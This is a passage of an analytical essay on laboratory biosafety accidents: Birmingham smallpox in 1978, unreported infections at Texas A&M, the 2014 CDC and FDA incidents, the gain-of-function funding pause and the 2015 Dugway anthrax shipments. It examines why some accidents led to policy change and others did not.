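Shooter had favoured an airborne route. A service duct ran from an outer room of the laboratory to a small room above it, where Parker telephoned suppliers several times a day. The laboratory handled the relevant strain on July 24 and 25, and Parker placed unusually many orders on July 25. Investigators released tracer particles in the laboratory and recovered some in the telephone room. Shooter also accepted that a colleague who visited both the laboratory and Parker's darkroom could have carried the virus on hands or clothes.

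The tracer tests showed that particles could travel the route, but not that enough live virus had done so to cause infection. Some experts who had worked with smallpox doubted that normal laboratory work released enough virus into the air, and Shooter knew of no proven case of airborne infection from laboratory cultures. His best precedent was a German hospital where a patient had infected people on the floors above in 1970, but the virus there came from a sick person rather than a laboratory culture.

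The university took the verdict as proof that it was in no way at fault and said that much of Shooter's assessment was wrong. Yet an MP, in a question recorded in Hansard (1980), referred to an "admission of liability" by the university, presumably in a separate civil claim. Mark Pallen's later book, *The Last Days of Smallpox*, reviewed by Mortimer (2018), offers another explanation of the escape. The dispute bears on who was to blame, but it matters less for the comparison with 1966, because the government ordered its inquiry on suspicion, without waiting for proof.

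### New controls and fewer stocks

On January 24, 1979, Ennals told the Commons that the voluntary arrangements would become legally binding. Laboratories would have to notify the authorities before holding the most dangerous pathogens, and the government would consult on a licensing system. He needed no new Act, because the 1974 law already allowed him to make regulations. Several years earlier, the working party set up after the London deaths had already expected legal powers to follow. In July 1980, nearly two years after the outbreak, the government was still consulting on some of Shooter's recommendations.

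ASTMS tried to use the occasion to win broader changes. In a debate recorded in Hansard, its president, the MP Doug Hoyle, called for a public inquiry and for union members on the advisory group. He also wanted to end the Crown immunity that protected National Health Service laboratories from prosecution. Hoyle and Jenkins were policy entrepreneurs in Kingdon's terms. Their model was the advisory group on genetic manipulation, which already included union representatives.

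The international effect was quicker. The number of laboratories worldwide that kept smallpox virus fell from 13 in 1978 to 7 in 1979. The outbreak sped up a reduction already under way. WHO had wanted fewer such laboratories since at least 1977, when it refused to make Birmingham one of its permanent centres, and Bedson had already agreed to stop smallpox work by the end of 1978. Shooter's findings suggest that this deadline may also have contributed to the accident, because the laboratory was hurrying through 22 additional strains that summer and Parker probably caught one of them. According to *Cases of high consequence infectious diseases identified in the UK, 1962–2023* (2025), two facilities now hold the virus, although forgotten vials were found elsewhere in 2014.

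### Why the responses differed

| | Birmingham, 1966 | London, 1973 | Birmingham, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the virus | Variola minor | Variola major | Variola major |
| Cases | 69 to 73 | 4 | 2 |
| Deaths from smallpox | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| First illness to diagnosis | 10 weeks | 11 days | 13 days |
| Smallpox elsewhere | Endemic in many countries | Endemic in parts of Asia and Africa | No natural case since October 1977 |
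| Official inquiry into the source | None | Yes | Yes, ordered before Parker died |
| What followed for laboratories | A private inspection of one laboratory | A voluntary code and an advisory group | A promise of legal controls, and fewer stocks worldwide |

The largest outbreak led to the least action, so the number of cases does not explain the response. The number of deaths explains it better, but the outbreak that killed nobody was also the one that doctors took longest to recognise. By the time they did, the photographer had been back at work for weeks, and the medical school had killed the monkeys he had photographed, which were another possible source of the infection. Because the disease was mild, the outbreak caused less alarm and its origin was harder to trace.

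The state of smallpox worldwide mattered too. In 1966 a foreign traveller was a plausible source of infection. By August 1978, WHO was about to certify that the disease had been eradicated, and a laboratory was almost the only possible source. A single case would have been extraordinary whether or not the patient survived. On Birkland's criteria, the 1978 outbreak was far rarer than the one in 1966, and it revealed a future harm as well as causing an immediate one, because any remaining stock of the virus could bring the disease back.

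The government investigated the laboratory after the London outbreak even though an infected traveller had arrived in the city from Calcutta only weeks earlier, so an inquiry did not require smallpox to be nearly eradicated. But London had both deaths and an obvious source, so it cannot show which of the two mattered more. The timing in 1978 suggests that a credible suspicion about the laboratory, together with a dangerous strain, was enough to start an official investigation. These cases cannot show how much Parker's death contributed to the later publicity and pressure for legal controls.

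There was also no Health and Safety at Work Act in 1966 under which to prosecute the university. By 1978 the country had already had one fatal laboratory outbreak and had set up a body to prevent another, so officials had to explain why their own reforms had failed. The 1966 outbreak also became more useful to critics. In his speech, Hoyle spoke of "at least three outbreaks" since 1966, counting the mild one, which nobody had formally investigated, with the two that had killed people.

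## Unreported infections at Texas A&M University, 2006–2007

In February 2006 a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis. She became seriously ill before she recovered, so the case did involve a casualty, but the public did not hear of it for fourteen months. It became national news in 2007, after a small watchdog group found that the university had never reported it to the federal government as the law required.

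### An infection that nobody noticed

Keith Rhodes, in *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), reconstructed the accident for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress. On February 9, 2006, the worker, an experienced tuberculosis researcher, helped colleagues operate a chamber that exposes animals to airborne bacteria, in this case *Brucella*. She was not trained or authorised to work with *Brucella*, and afterwards she cleaned the chamber as she would have after a tuberculosis experiment. She wore a respirator, which protects against tuberculosis, but her glasses did not fit tightly. Investigators concluded that the bacteria had entered through her eyes.

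CDC inspectors came thirteen days later on a routine visit. They listed 47 departures from the rules and missed the infection, as anyone would have, because the worker still felt well. She fell ill more than six weeks after the experiment, and her doctor diagnosed flu. Only when a specialist found an unknown microorganism in her blood did she remember the *Brucella*. A state laboratory confirmed brucellosis on April 16, 66 days after the exposure. (Rhodes gives 62 days, but his own dates make it 66.)

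The head of the *Brucella* laboratory had his other staff tested and told the university's biosafety officer. The officer should then have made sure that a report went to the federal program, but none did. The diagnosis still reached CDC, according to testimony by Eddie Davis, the university's interim president, printed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Germs, Viruses, and Secrets* (2008). The county health department had entered the test result in a public health database, which automatically sent it to CDC. Apparently nobody at CDC connected a case of brucellosis in Texas with a laboratory that the agency regulated.

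Also in April 2006, a hospital told the university that three workers in another laboratory had tested positive for exposure to the Q fever bacterium, according to the Sunshine Project's *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again (Q Fever Cluster)*. None became ill. The university did not report these results either.

### How the infections became public

The Sunshine Project, a watchdog group in Austin, Texas, monitored research on biological weapons agents. CIDRAP's *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab* reports that the group came to Texas A&M while looking into laboratories competing to host a new national biodefence facility. In October 2006 its director, Edward Hammond, used the state's open-records law to request the university's records of laboratory accidents. The federal exemption that kept select agent reports secret did not cover a state university's own files.

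In November the university gave Hammond a document that mentioned a single brucellosis incident. That same month, GAO staff met the university officials who knew about the infections and asked whether any worker had ever been exposed to a select agent. The officials disclosed no exposures. Scoop reported that the university released e-mails about the infection to Hammond on April 10, 2007. The university also notified CDC that month.

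Davis told Congress that the failure to report was human error, made worse by weak controls. That is plausible for April 2006, because the biosafety officer was an industrial hygienist with no biosafety training who had taken the job when his predecessor retired. But error does not explain the silence at the November meeting well. The officer also later gave GAO a report on the infection that was dated June 2006 but discussed incidents from 2007, and the university never explained the discrepancy. Still, officials determined to hide everything would probably not have given Hammond a document that mentioned brucellosis.

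On April 20, 2007, CDC stopped the laboratory's work on *Brucella* and all aerosol experiments with select agents at the university. Four days later the university reported the Q fever results. Rhodes says that CDC's inspectors had found them, while Davis said that the university had found them after the inspectors left. The Sunshine Project made them public in late June. On June 30, CDC suspended all of the university's select agent work, the first time it had done this to a whole institution. CDC had known of the results for two months by then, so the publicity may have affected the timing, although the agency's investigation was also still going on.

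An 18-member CDC team arrived on July 23. CDC found that unauthorised people had had access to select agents, staff had run experiments without permission, and the university could not account for some vials and animals. CDC also referred the case to the inspector general of its parent department, who could impose a civil fine of up to $500,000 per violation. The university later paid a fine.

### The infection and the disclosure as separate events

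Birkland's criteria give quite different results for the infection in 2006 and the disclosure in 2007.

| Criterion | The infection, 2006 | The disclosure, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Only in hindsight, since nobody noticed the exposure on the day | Yes, the e-mails came out on a known date |
| Relatively rare | Yes, among recorded illnesses from select agents | Uncertain, because nobody knows how many infections go unreported |
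| Harm, or future harm revealed | One illness, with little risk to others | No new illness, but evidence that regulators could miss infections |
| Concentrated | Yes, on one worker and her colleagues | At first on one university, then on any town with such a laboratory |
| Known to officials and the public together | No, the public did not know | Nearly, since both learned of it in April 2007 |

The biggest difference is in the last row. Regulators and the public learned of the infection at about the same time because the university had kept it from the regulators. If the university had reported the infection on time, CDC would have known a year before anyone else, and the public might have seen only one more case in an annual total. Late reporting therefore helped to meet Birkland's requirement that officials and the public learn of an event simultaneously, which proper reporting usually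 prevents.

The disclosure also shifted the story's focus from the worker to the university. The worker did not testify to Congress, and Davis said that as far as he knew she had no complaint against the university. The case therefore lacked the sympathetic victim on whom disaster coverage often depends, but a well-known university that had broken the rules was an adequate substitute. By contrast, the official report on the 2008 case of an infected cow did not name the institution that USDA had fined.

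### From an illness to a failure of oversight

Hammond presented the infections as a test of whether the government would enforce its own rules. In June 2007 he said that if it did not punish Texas A&M severely, the rules "might as well be tossed in the trash can". His press release called *Brucella* and the Q fever bacterium "bioweapons agents". Representative Gene Green, a Texas Democrat, later questioned that term because both bacteria occur in nature. Robbin Weyant, who ran CDC's select agent division, replied that the agents on the list could be both naturally occurring and bioweapons agents.

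The order in which the documents came out also helped him. The *Brucella* case in April could have been a single lapse, but the Q fever results in June suggested a pattern. Kingdon thought a second air crash could similarly change how people saw the first.

Hammond had been making this case for years. In 2004 the Sunshine Project published a report calling local biosafety committees a failure. He was thus a policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's sense, since he had diagnosed the problem before the event that supported his diagnosis. In *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* (2007), he told Congress that the number of laboratories handling biological weapons agents had grown unsafely since 2002 and that secrecy made the danger worse.

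### Why the hearing was about laboratory growth

A subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce held its hearing on October 4, 2007. Joe Barton, the committee's senior Republican, believed it was the first congressional hearing on the safety and security of the country's biological laboratories. The hearing's title referred to the laboratories' "silent proliferation". Texas A&M was only one part of the hearing, though Inside Higher Ed noted that Davis had a panel to himself.

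The growth began after the 2001 anthrax mailings, which were clearly a focusing event. They infected 22 people and killed five, and some members of the committee had been working in the Capitol complex at the time. Congress funded research into vaccines and treatments, as well as laboratories for that research. The number of maximum-containment laboratories rose from 5 before the attacks to 15, including at least one still in planning. Another 1,356 level 3 laboratories were registered to hold select agents. Nobody knew the total number of level 3 laboratories, and none of the 12 federal agencies that GAO surveyed was responsible for finding out.

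GAO had started its work in August 2006, eight months before the disclosure, and the subcommittee's chairman, Bart Stupak, traced the inquiry back to 2005. The laboratories were therefore already on Congress's agenda when the Texas A&M case became public. The case gave the inquiry a concrete example and probably a larger audience. The Los Angeles Times' *Research into potent bioagents increases the risk* (2007), published the day before the hearing, opened with the infected worker and then discussed the boom in research funding. American City and County's *Lack Of Supervision At Biodefense Labs Stirs Debate* credited the exposures with helping to bring the issue to national attention.

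Rhodes argued that every laboratory carries some risk of human error, so more laboratories mean more risk overall, and that new, less experienced laboratories are the most dangerous. Texas A&M does not fit the second claim well, because it had worked with *Brucella* since the late 1970s and had run level 3 laboratories since the mid-1990s. The case better supports his point that federal oversight relied mostly on laboratories to police themselves. If that system could miss an infection at an established university, it could miss more as laboratories were added.

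He combined the case with two other incidents from 2007. Foot-and-mouth virus had infected cattle near the laboratories at Pirbright in England, and lightning had cut the power to CDC's new maximum-containment building in Atlanta. The building did not yet hold live agents, so the power cut was a near miss at most, and it probably would not have reached Congress alone. CDC's safety director, Casey Chosewood, defended the building much as the nuclear industry had defended Three Mile Island. He compared the power cut to a household circuit breaker tripping when it should, and said that other safeguards would have contained any pathogen.

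### What changed and what was only proposed

The most definite changes by October 2007 were at the university. Its select agent work had stopped, and it was recruiting a more experienced scientist to oversee biosafety and reporting to CDC. Its new registration application was already 900 pages long and covered four laboratories that Davis said would fit inside the hearing room.

CDC promised to change its inspections. It planned to interview more laboratory workers and to read health records and the minutes of biosafety committees, which might contain evidence of unreported infections. It could already inspect without warning but normally did not, and Weyant said only that CDC should consider doing so. CDC also planned an outside review of its program, and the inspector general's audit was due in 2008.

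The hearing created no binding rule, and changes to the law were still only proposals. Green said his office would draft a bill on safety training. GAO was preparing to recommend who should oversee the laboratories, and four federal departments had agreed to set up a task force.

The rules at the time required laboratories to report an "occupational exposure" but did not define it, which mattered a good deal at Texas A&M. Only about half of people infected with Q fever become ill. Raised antibodies may indicate an infection, but they do not show when or where it happened. The university pointed out that one of the three workers concerned had come from a laboratory in China where the bacterium was present, and that another said his exposure was many years old. CDC thought all three exposures had occurred in Texas. It was drafting new guidance at the time of the hearing, and by 2020 the regulations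 defined "occupational exposure".

### Whether punishment encourages reporting

The effect of punishing late reports depends on what a laboratory expects if it stays silent. Suppose that reporting an accident on time does the laboratory an amount of harm *c*, through paperwork, bad publicity and lost research, that the penalty for hiding the accident is *P*, and that the chance of discovery is *q*. A laboratory that cares only about these consequences will report if *c* is less than *qP*. A heavier penalty for hiding accidents therefore encourages prompt reporting, while punishing the accident itself raises *c* and discourages it.

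At Texas A&M the chance of discovery, *q*, must have looked small, since a routine inspection had found nothing. If it were one in twenty (an invented figure), the expected cost of the maximum fine of $500,000 would be only $25,000. A suspension of all select agent research was a much greater threat, but no institution had received one before.

Once the reporting deadline has passed, a laboratory that reports late is certain to face the full penalty, while one that stays silent faces it only if somebody finds out. A penalty that encourages laboratories to report on the first day therefore discourages them from reporting six months later, which was roughly the university's position when GAO staff visited in November 2006. A lower penalty for late reports would reduce this problem, as long as reporting late was still worse for the laboratory than reporting on time.

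The university's later behaviour suggests that punishment can both encourage and discourage reporting. After the disclosure, it began to report every raised antibody level among its staff. Then it told CDC that it considered workers exposed only if they had symptoms, and it stopped reporting antibody results alone. Davis also told the subcommittee that the suspension of all select agent work had come shortly after the university reported the Q fever results. Other laboratories could have concluded that reporting was risky. Davis and Representative Michael Burgess, another Texan, favoured no-fault reporting, though Davis had an obvious interest in it.

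Nationally, the number of possible releases that laboratories reported rose every year from 2007 to 2010. Fear of ending up like Texas A&M may have contributed, but so may clearer guidance, and the figures do not measure how many accidents still went unreported. Many of the new reports came from clinical and other exempt laboratories, which risked less by reporting because they had no registration for CDC to suspend. Without their reports, the total for 2010 would be at most 97, still about eight times the yearly average for all laboratories before 2007.

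## Anthrax, smallpox vials and bird flu at US government laboratories, 2014–2015

The clearest exception to the rule that accidents without casualties change little came in the summer of 2014, when federal agencies announced three laboratory accidents in just over three weeks. The agencies disclosed these accidents themselves, whereas Texas A&M's infections became known because an outside group went looking for them. Nobody fell ill, yet a House subcommittee held a hearing within a month of the first announcement. On October 17, the US government stopped new funding for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, although none of the accidents had involved such an experiment.

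### Live anthrax at CDC

On June 5, 2014, a scientist at CDC's Atlanta campus treated anthrax bacteria with acid to kill them. The laboratory, which supports emergency testing for bioterrorism agents, was testing whether a mass spectrometer could identify anthrax faster than growing it in a dish. The next steps were planned for biosafety level 2 laboratories, where staff work without respirators, so the bacteria had to be dead before they left the level 3 laboratory.

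CDC (2014) reconstructed what went wrong in an internal review released on July 11. The scientist had borrowed the method from colleagues who used it on *Brucella*. Unlike *Brucella*, anthrax forms spores, which resist chemicals. After treating the samples for ten minutes, the scientist spread a little of each on culture plates. Nothing had grown after 24 hours (the colleagues recommended waiting 48), so the scientist took the samples out of the level 3 laboratory and passed portions to two other laboratories between June 6 and 12.

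The plates should then have gone into a steriliser, but the scientist had trouble opening its door and put them back in the incubator. On June 13 a colleague went to throw them away and found anthrax growing on one. CDC's reviewers acknowledged that nobody would have discovered the mistake if the plates had gone into the steriliser.

On June 19, six days after the discovery, CDC announced that about 75 staff were under observation or taking antibiotics. It rated the risk of infection as very low in the statement, which Infection Control Today published as *CDC Lab Determines Possible Staff Exposure to Anthrax* (2014). The agency's director, Thomas Frieden, later put the number of staff at 81 in his testimony to Congress, *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*. None of them developed anthrax, and by June 30 CDC had concluded that only about half could have come into contact with the bacteria.

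Probably nobody inhaled a live spore, and CDC called exposure "extremely unlikely" but not impossible. The plate that grew anthrax held bacteria that had spent only ten minutes in the chemicals meant to kill them, while the samples that left the laboratory had been treated for 24 hours. The 24-hour treatment killed all the ordinary bacterial cells. When CDC later tested it on 50,000 spores, four colonies grew, which implies that about one spore in 12,500 survived.

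The reviewers concluded that the main cause was the lack of a written plan approved by a senior scientist. The supervisor had also asked for a virulent strain when a harmless one would have been enough, and had missed published papers showing that anthrax samples need filtering. The same laboratory had made a similar mistake in 2006, when it sent live anthrax to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and a private laboratory, believing it was dead. It then introduced new checks for anthrax DNA samples, but nobody applied them to the 2014 samples, which were protein extracts.

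The Associated Press (2014) reminded readers of the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. It also quoted Scott Becker, head of the Association of Public Health Laboratories, who thought the CDC incident was the largest potential laboratory exposure to anthrax since 2001. Becker read CDC's first statement as pointing to human error, "not a system failure". In its own review three weeks later, CDC blamed both human error and system failure.

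### Smallpox in a cold room

On July 1 a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist was clearing a shared cold room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Bethesda, Maryland. He opened cardboard boxes that were not his and found glass vials, one of them labelled "Variola", the smallpox virus. The twelve boxes held 327 vials from roughly 1946 to 1964, and six were labelled as smallpox, including two as the mild form. Only two laboratories in the world, one at CDC and one in Russia, were supposed to have the virus.

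CDC announced the find a week later, on July 8, in a statement that MLO reproduced in *CDC issues media statement on newly discovered smallpox specimens* (2014). Safety staff had identified no risk of infection to workers or the public. The only damaged vial in the boxes appeared to hold an extract of normal spleen, which is harmless. According to RAPS, FDA disclosed on July 16 that the boxes had also contained dengue virus, influenza virus and the Q fever bacterium.

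The cause was mainly neglect. In its review of the discovery, FDA (2016) found that no single person was responsible for the room. The agency had not made a complete inventory when smallpox was eradicated in 1980, or when the select agent program began in 2003. The scientist who found the vials had used the room since 1992 and recalled that items were already stored there then.

FDA also handled the vials poorly on the day they were discovered. The safety official responsible for select agents heard about them about five hours after the discovery, and an FDA manager then carried the boxes by hand to another building, contrary to packaging guidelines. Although the vials had been there for decades, officials and the public learned of them within a week of each other. This made the discovery a sudden event in Birkland's sense, unlike the neglect that led to it.

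### Bird flu in the wrong sample

The third accident began on January 17, 2014, in CDC's influenza laboratory. A scientist was growing samples of two bird flu viruses: H9N2, which usually causes mild disease in poultry, and H5N1, which can kill people. Somehow H5N1 got into the H9N2. Good practice was to handle the H9N2 first, decontaminate the cabinet and then handle the H5N1, and the whole procedure would take at least 90 minutes. Freezer and exit records show that the scientist spent at most 51 minutes, including a compulsory shower. The scientist admitted hurrying to a noon meeting but could not remember what had happened.

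According to CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014), CDC sent some of the sample to a Department of Agriculture poultry laboratory in Georgia on March 12. Chickens there died, though H9N2 alone should not have killed them, and on May 23 the laboratory told CDC that the sample contained H5N1. The team that had sent it confirmed this the same day but did not tell its superiors. Another CDC team continued to use the contaminated virus and learned of the H5N1 only on June 23, when it asked about odd test results.

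CDC's leaders learned of the mistake on July 9 and the public on July 11, seven weeks after the team had confirmed it. According to *CDC director kept in the dark after deadly avian flu strain*, Frieden called it the most distressing of the recent incidents, partly because it happened in a laboratory he was proud of and partly because he learned of it so late.

CDC knew of nobody who had been exposed to the H5N1. Everyone who handled the sample had worked under the containment that H5N1 requires, so the team's leader thought there was nothing to report. The virus had not escaped, so there had been no "release". The reviewers criticised the leader's judgement because CDC had moved a select agent without permission, but they found that federal guidance did not list such a transfer among the releases that laboratories must report. The annual count of releases could therefore have left out this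 accident, one of the best-known in a laboratory that decade.

The reviewers blamed the contamination on a departure from good practice and the lack of a written procedure. The laboratory had not kept notes of the procedure, and it did not test samples for other flu viruses before shipping them. Staff were also under pressure to produce data for a World Health Organization meeting in February, and this deadline may have contributed, as one may have in Birmingham in 1978.

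### Three accidents become one problem

News of the three accidents came out close together, although they had happened further apart. The smallpox vials were at least fifty years old, the bird flu contamination dated from January, and only the anthrax accident took place in June.

This was partly chance, since FDA was moving its laboratories that summer. But the first accident also helped reveal others. CDC's leaders learned of the flu contamination while finishing the anthrax review and added it to the document. They also listed three older mistakes, in which CDC laboratories had sent out live anthrax, live botulism bacteria and the wrong strain of *Brucella*. The anthrax accident may also have made the flu team more willing to report in July. CDC did not mention this in its account and attributed the delay to uncertainty about the rules and difficulty finding a date when everyone could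 meet.

The *New York Times* article on the smallpox vials, excerpted in SEJ's *Six Vials of Smallpox Discovered in Laboratory Near Washington* (2014), described their discovery as the second incident in a month to reveal government mishandling of deadly agents. As in Kingdon's example of air crashes, the second incident made the first look less like a fluke.

On July 11, Frieden stopped all biological material from leaving CDC's level 3 and level 4 laboratories. He had already closed the anthrax laboratory, and the flu laboratory closed too. The halt covered far more than the two laboratories at fault, and Medical Xpress (2014) quoted him as saying that CDC had to examine its culture of safety "throughout all our laboratories".

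Five days later he testified before the oversight subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, where Texas A&M's interim president had appeared in 2007. He could have used the defence that the nuclear industry used after Three Mile Island, since nobody was ill and the acid had probably worked. He mentioned both facts but said that they excused nothing. He told the subcommittee that CDC had corrected individual mistakes in the past but had not dealt effectively with "the broader pattern of inadequate laboratory safety".

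Frieden had reasons to admit a pattern. Doing so made the reforms he had announced look equal to the problem, and he could hardly have claimed that the system had worked when a steriliser door had led to the discovery. Whatever his motives, he helped to widen the issue, though he was the person best placed to contain it. He also said that further reports of accidents might reflect better reporting rather than worse safety, which would have made later discoveries less damaging to CDC.

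The White House then extended the response to other agencies. In a memorandum of August 18, described in its *Enhancing Biosafety and Biosecurity in the United States*, it urged every department that worked with infectious agents to hold a "Safety Stand-Down" that included an immediate search for unregistered select agents. The White House's *Ensuring Biosafety and Biosecurity in U.S. Laboratories* adds that the request covered outside laboratories with federal funding. The memorandum was not legally binding, but the FDA, for example, searched all its storage areas in the following months, including those where it did not expect to find anything dangerous.

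### The Cambridge Working Group

The measures so far concerned the kinds of mistake that CDC and FDA had made. On July 14, three days after CDC's report and two days before the hearing, a group of scientists and other experts called the Cambridge Working Group (2014) issued a broader statement. It covered "potential pandemic pathogens", meaning new strains, created in laboratories, that might spread easily between people. The group asked for limits on such work until the risks and benefits had been properly assessed.

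The statement opened with the smallpox, anthrax and bird flu incidents, which the group took as reminders that even the most secure laboratories are fallible. The group added that accidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week in American laboratories and becoming more frequent. CIDRAP's *Experts call for risk-benefit talks on lab-modified pathogens* quotes the group's warning that an accidental infection with one of the new viruses could set off outbreaks.

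The figure of two a week was, if anything, too low, since laboratories had reported nearly four possible releases a week in 2013. The claim that accidents were increasing is more doubtful, because the number of reports had fallen since 2010.

The argument depends mainly on the inference from the incidents to engineered viruses. Let *p* be the chance that a laboratory infects somebody in a given year, and *q* the chance that such an infection starts an outbreak. The yearly chance of an outbreak is then about *pq*. The incidents gave people reason to think that *p* was higher than they had supposed, even in good laboratories, but provided no evidence about *q*. For anthrax, *q* is close to zero because people hardly ever catch it from one another. For a flu virus designed to spread through the air, *q* might be large, which was why the group worried, but the evidence for that had to come from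 elsewhere. Defenders of the research could also reply that laboratories doing such work might be more careful than the ones that had just failed.

The group was drawing on a dispute more than two years old. Two research teams had made headlines in 2011 and 2012 by giving H5N1 the ability to spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared an accident or misuse, while supporters hoped to learn which natural strains were dangerous. Flu researchers voluntarily paused the work for about a year. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on such research, had urged caution but by July 2014 had been idle for two years. Several of its former members signed the new statement.

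Like Hammond in 2007, the signatories were policy entrepreneurs whose solution was older than the accidents.

### The funding pause

On October 17, 2014, the U.S. government (2014) paused new funding for some "gain-of-function" research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Gain-of-function research broadly means work that gives an organism any new or stronger ability, but the pause covered only projects that could be expected to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. Agency heads could make exceptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security.

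NIH at first identified 18 projects that might be affected. The government stopped work under contracts and asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. Meanwhile, the biosecurity board was to weigh risks and benefits, and the National Research Council was to hold a conference. The government expected to have a new policy within a year, but the pause lasted until December 2017. The subject has stayed on the agenda since then, and *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) introduced bans on federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research.

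Some scientists had resisted restrictions from the start. In a July letter, the American Society for Microbiology wanted the public protected "without unduly encumbering legitimate fundamental scientific research", according to a note published with the journal reprint of CDC's anthrax review.

### How far the accidents caused the pause

In a question-and-answer document published that November, the U.S. government (2014) said the year's accidents at federal laboratories had led it to reconsider the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) gives the same reason. Official reasons are not always the real ones, but the government had little to gain by citing embarrassing accidents if it had paused funding for another reason.

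But the accidents do not explain what the pause covered. Two of the three pathogens, anthrax and smallpox, fell outside it. The H5N1 in the contaminated sample came from a patient in Vietnam and was not engineered. A response based on the accidents alone would have looked like the August memorandum, with its inventories and safety reviews. The idea of halting one type of experiment came from the older dispute. In *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, Akst mentioned both the recent safety lapses and the H5N1 experiments that made headlines in 2012.

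However, critics had pressed their case since the end of 2011 without getting a government-wide halt to funding, and they got one only in the autumn of 2014, about three months after the Cambridge statement. This timing suggests that something had changed, and the accidents are the most obvious explanation.

Ebola may also have influenced the pause in funding for gain-of-function research. The largest outbreak ever recorded was under way in West Africa, and two health workers in Texas had just caught the virus from a patient. KFF's *U.S. Government Temporarily Suspends New Funding For ‘Gain-Of-Function’ Research On Infectious Diseases* quotes a *Nature* report that opened with the Texas cases before turning to the pause. In its questions and answers, the government denied that the pause was related to its efforts against Ebola, explaining that the pause did not apply to Ebola research. That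 explanation leaves open whether public fear of the disease made the decision easier or affected its date.

The Texas infections probably came too late to have started the process. The White House had ordered its safety review in August, and a policy with exceptions, a timetable and roles for two advisory bodies takes time to prepare. The West African outbreak is harder to rule out as a cause, because it grew over the same months as the response to the accidents. Frieden mentioned it at the July hearing, but as a reason the country needed CDC's laboratories.

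The accidents seem to have brought the pause forward, perhaps by years, since the critics might otherwise have gone on waiting. The earlier dispute seems to have determined what it covered, because without the critics the government would have had little reason to connect a badly sterilised anthrax sample with experiments on ferrets.

### Live anthrax from Dugway

The next case involved far more laboratories. On May 22, 2015, a commercial laboratory told the Pentagon that it had received live anthrax from Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah. Dugway killed anthrax spores with gamma radiation for use in research and in testing detectors. The Defense Department made the mistake public at the end of May, according to Medical Xpress (2015), so the delay was nine days at most.

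The count of laboratories that had received samples grew for months. When the department published its review on July 23, the count was 86 laboratories in eight countries, and officials had monitored 21 people, according to Defense One's *You're Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015). The final count was 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries, which had received samples from 17 batches over 12 years. CDC established that figure with the department's help, according to a later U.S. Army investigation. GAO counted 575 shipments between 2004 and 2015.

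Nobody became infected, according to *Faulty protocols behind live anthrax shipments to labs* (Alexander, 2015), a Reuters report on the July review. The samples contained few live spores and travelled as liquid in vials, which Federal News Network reported as a reason why the risk to workers had been extremely small. The rule of three, also applied to the 2024 releases, gives a rough upper bound of 3/575, or about 0.5%, on the risk per shipment, since there was no illness in 575 shipments. Samples from one batch are not independent, so the true bound is looser, but a high risk would be hard to reconcile with twelve years in which nobody noticed anything wrong.

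The review team could not find a single root cause. According to findings quoted by Inside Defense, staff appeared to have followed their own protocols correctly, but the protocols were deficient in the radiation dose, the test for surviving spores and the precautions against contamination. Medical Xpress reported that Dugway was the largest producer of inactivated anthrax but did much less testing than other military laboratories.

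Testing a small share of a batch can easily miss a few live spores. If ten live spores remain and a laboratory cultures 5% of the batch (both numbers are invented), the chance that the test portion contains none of them is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the batch would usually pass. If the laboratory cultured half the batch, the chance would fall to about one in a thousand. Radiation may also have damaged some spores without killing them. The Army's investigators could not tell whether a better test would have caught the survivors at the time or whether the spores had somehow "healed" later. In 2014, anthrax had similarly appeared on CDC's plates only some time after the first day.

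U.S. Forces Korea's *Work Vows DoD's Live Anthrax Incident 'Will Never Happen Again'* (2015) quoted Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work calling the shipments "a massive institutional failure". Work ordered the secretaries of the Army and Navy to carry out the review team's reforms and report back, and asked for a further investigation into who was responsible. The Army's investigators found too little evidence to identify a single point of failure. PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax* reported that they did fault Brigadier General William King, a former commander of the Dugway laboratory, for actions that "perpetuated a complacent atmosphere".

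### Why the Defense Department handled it mostly alone

The Dugway case received wide coverage, and the same House subcommittee held a hearing on July 28, 2015, recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2015). With that title, the committee put part of the blame on the regulators, who had not noticed the problem in a decade. Congress later told GAO to check whether the Defense Department had carried out the Army's recommendations. But most of the remedies concerned the department's own laboratories, and no debate about a whole field of research followed.

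| | CDC anthrax, 2014 | Smallpox vials, 2014 | CDC bird flu, 2014 | Dugway anthrax, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People thought to be at risk | Up to 81 | None identified | None known | 21 monitored |
| Illnesses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discovery to public announcement | 6 days | 7 days | 49 days | At most 9 days |
| Original mistake to announcement | 2 weeks | Decades | About 6 months | Up to 11 years |
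| Laboratories outside the institution that received live material by mistake | 0 | 0 | 1 | 194 |

The failure at Dugway was larger than those at CDC, FDA and NIH, but it produced a smaller response. Health and Human Services, the parent department of all three agencies, differed from the Defense Department in having more power over laboratories it did not run. CDC helps regulate those laboratories and NIH funds much of their research, so a loss of confidence in either agency had consequences for the whole field. The Defense Department could order changes at Dugway but had less power over civilian laboratories. The number of departments involved cannot explain the difference in response, because CDC, FDA and NIH all belong to the same one.

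A general review of laboratory safety was already under way. In October 2015 the White House issued a 187-page plan addressed to 16 agencies, including the Defense Department. Scientific American's *White House Issues Recommendations on Improving Biosafety at Federal Labs* lists anthrax, bird flu and smallpox among the incidents that led to it, while CIDRAP's *White House releases detailed lab biosafety plan* traces it to actions announced in August 2014. The reforms that the Dugway shipments might have prompted had therefore begun nine months before the shipments were discovered.

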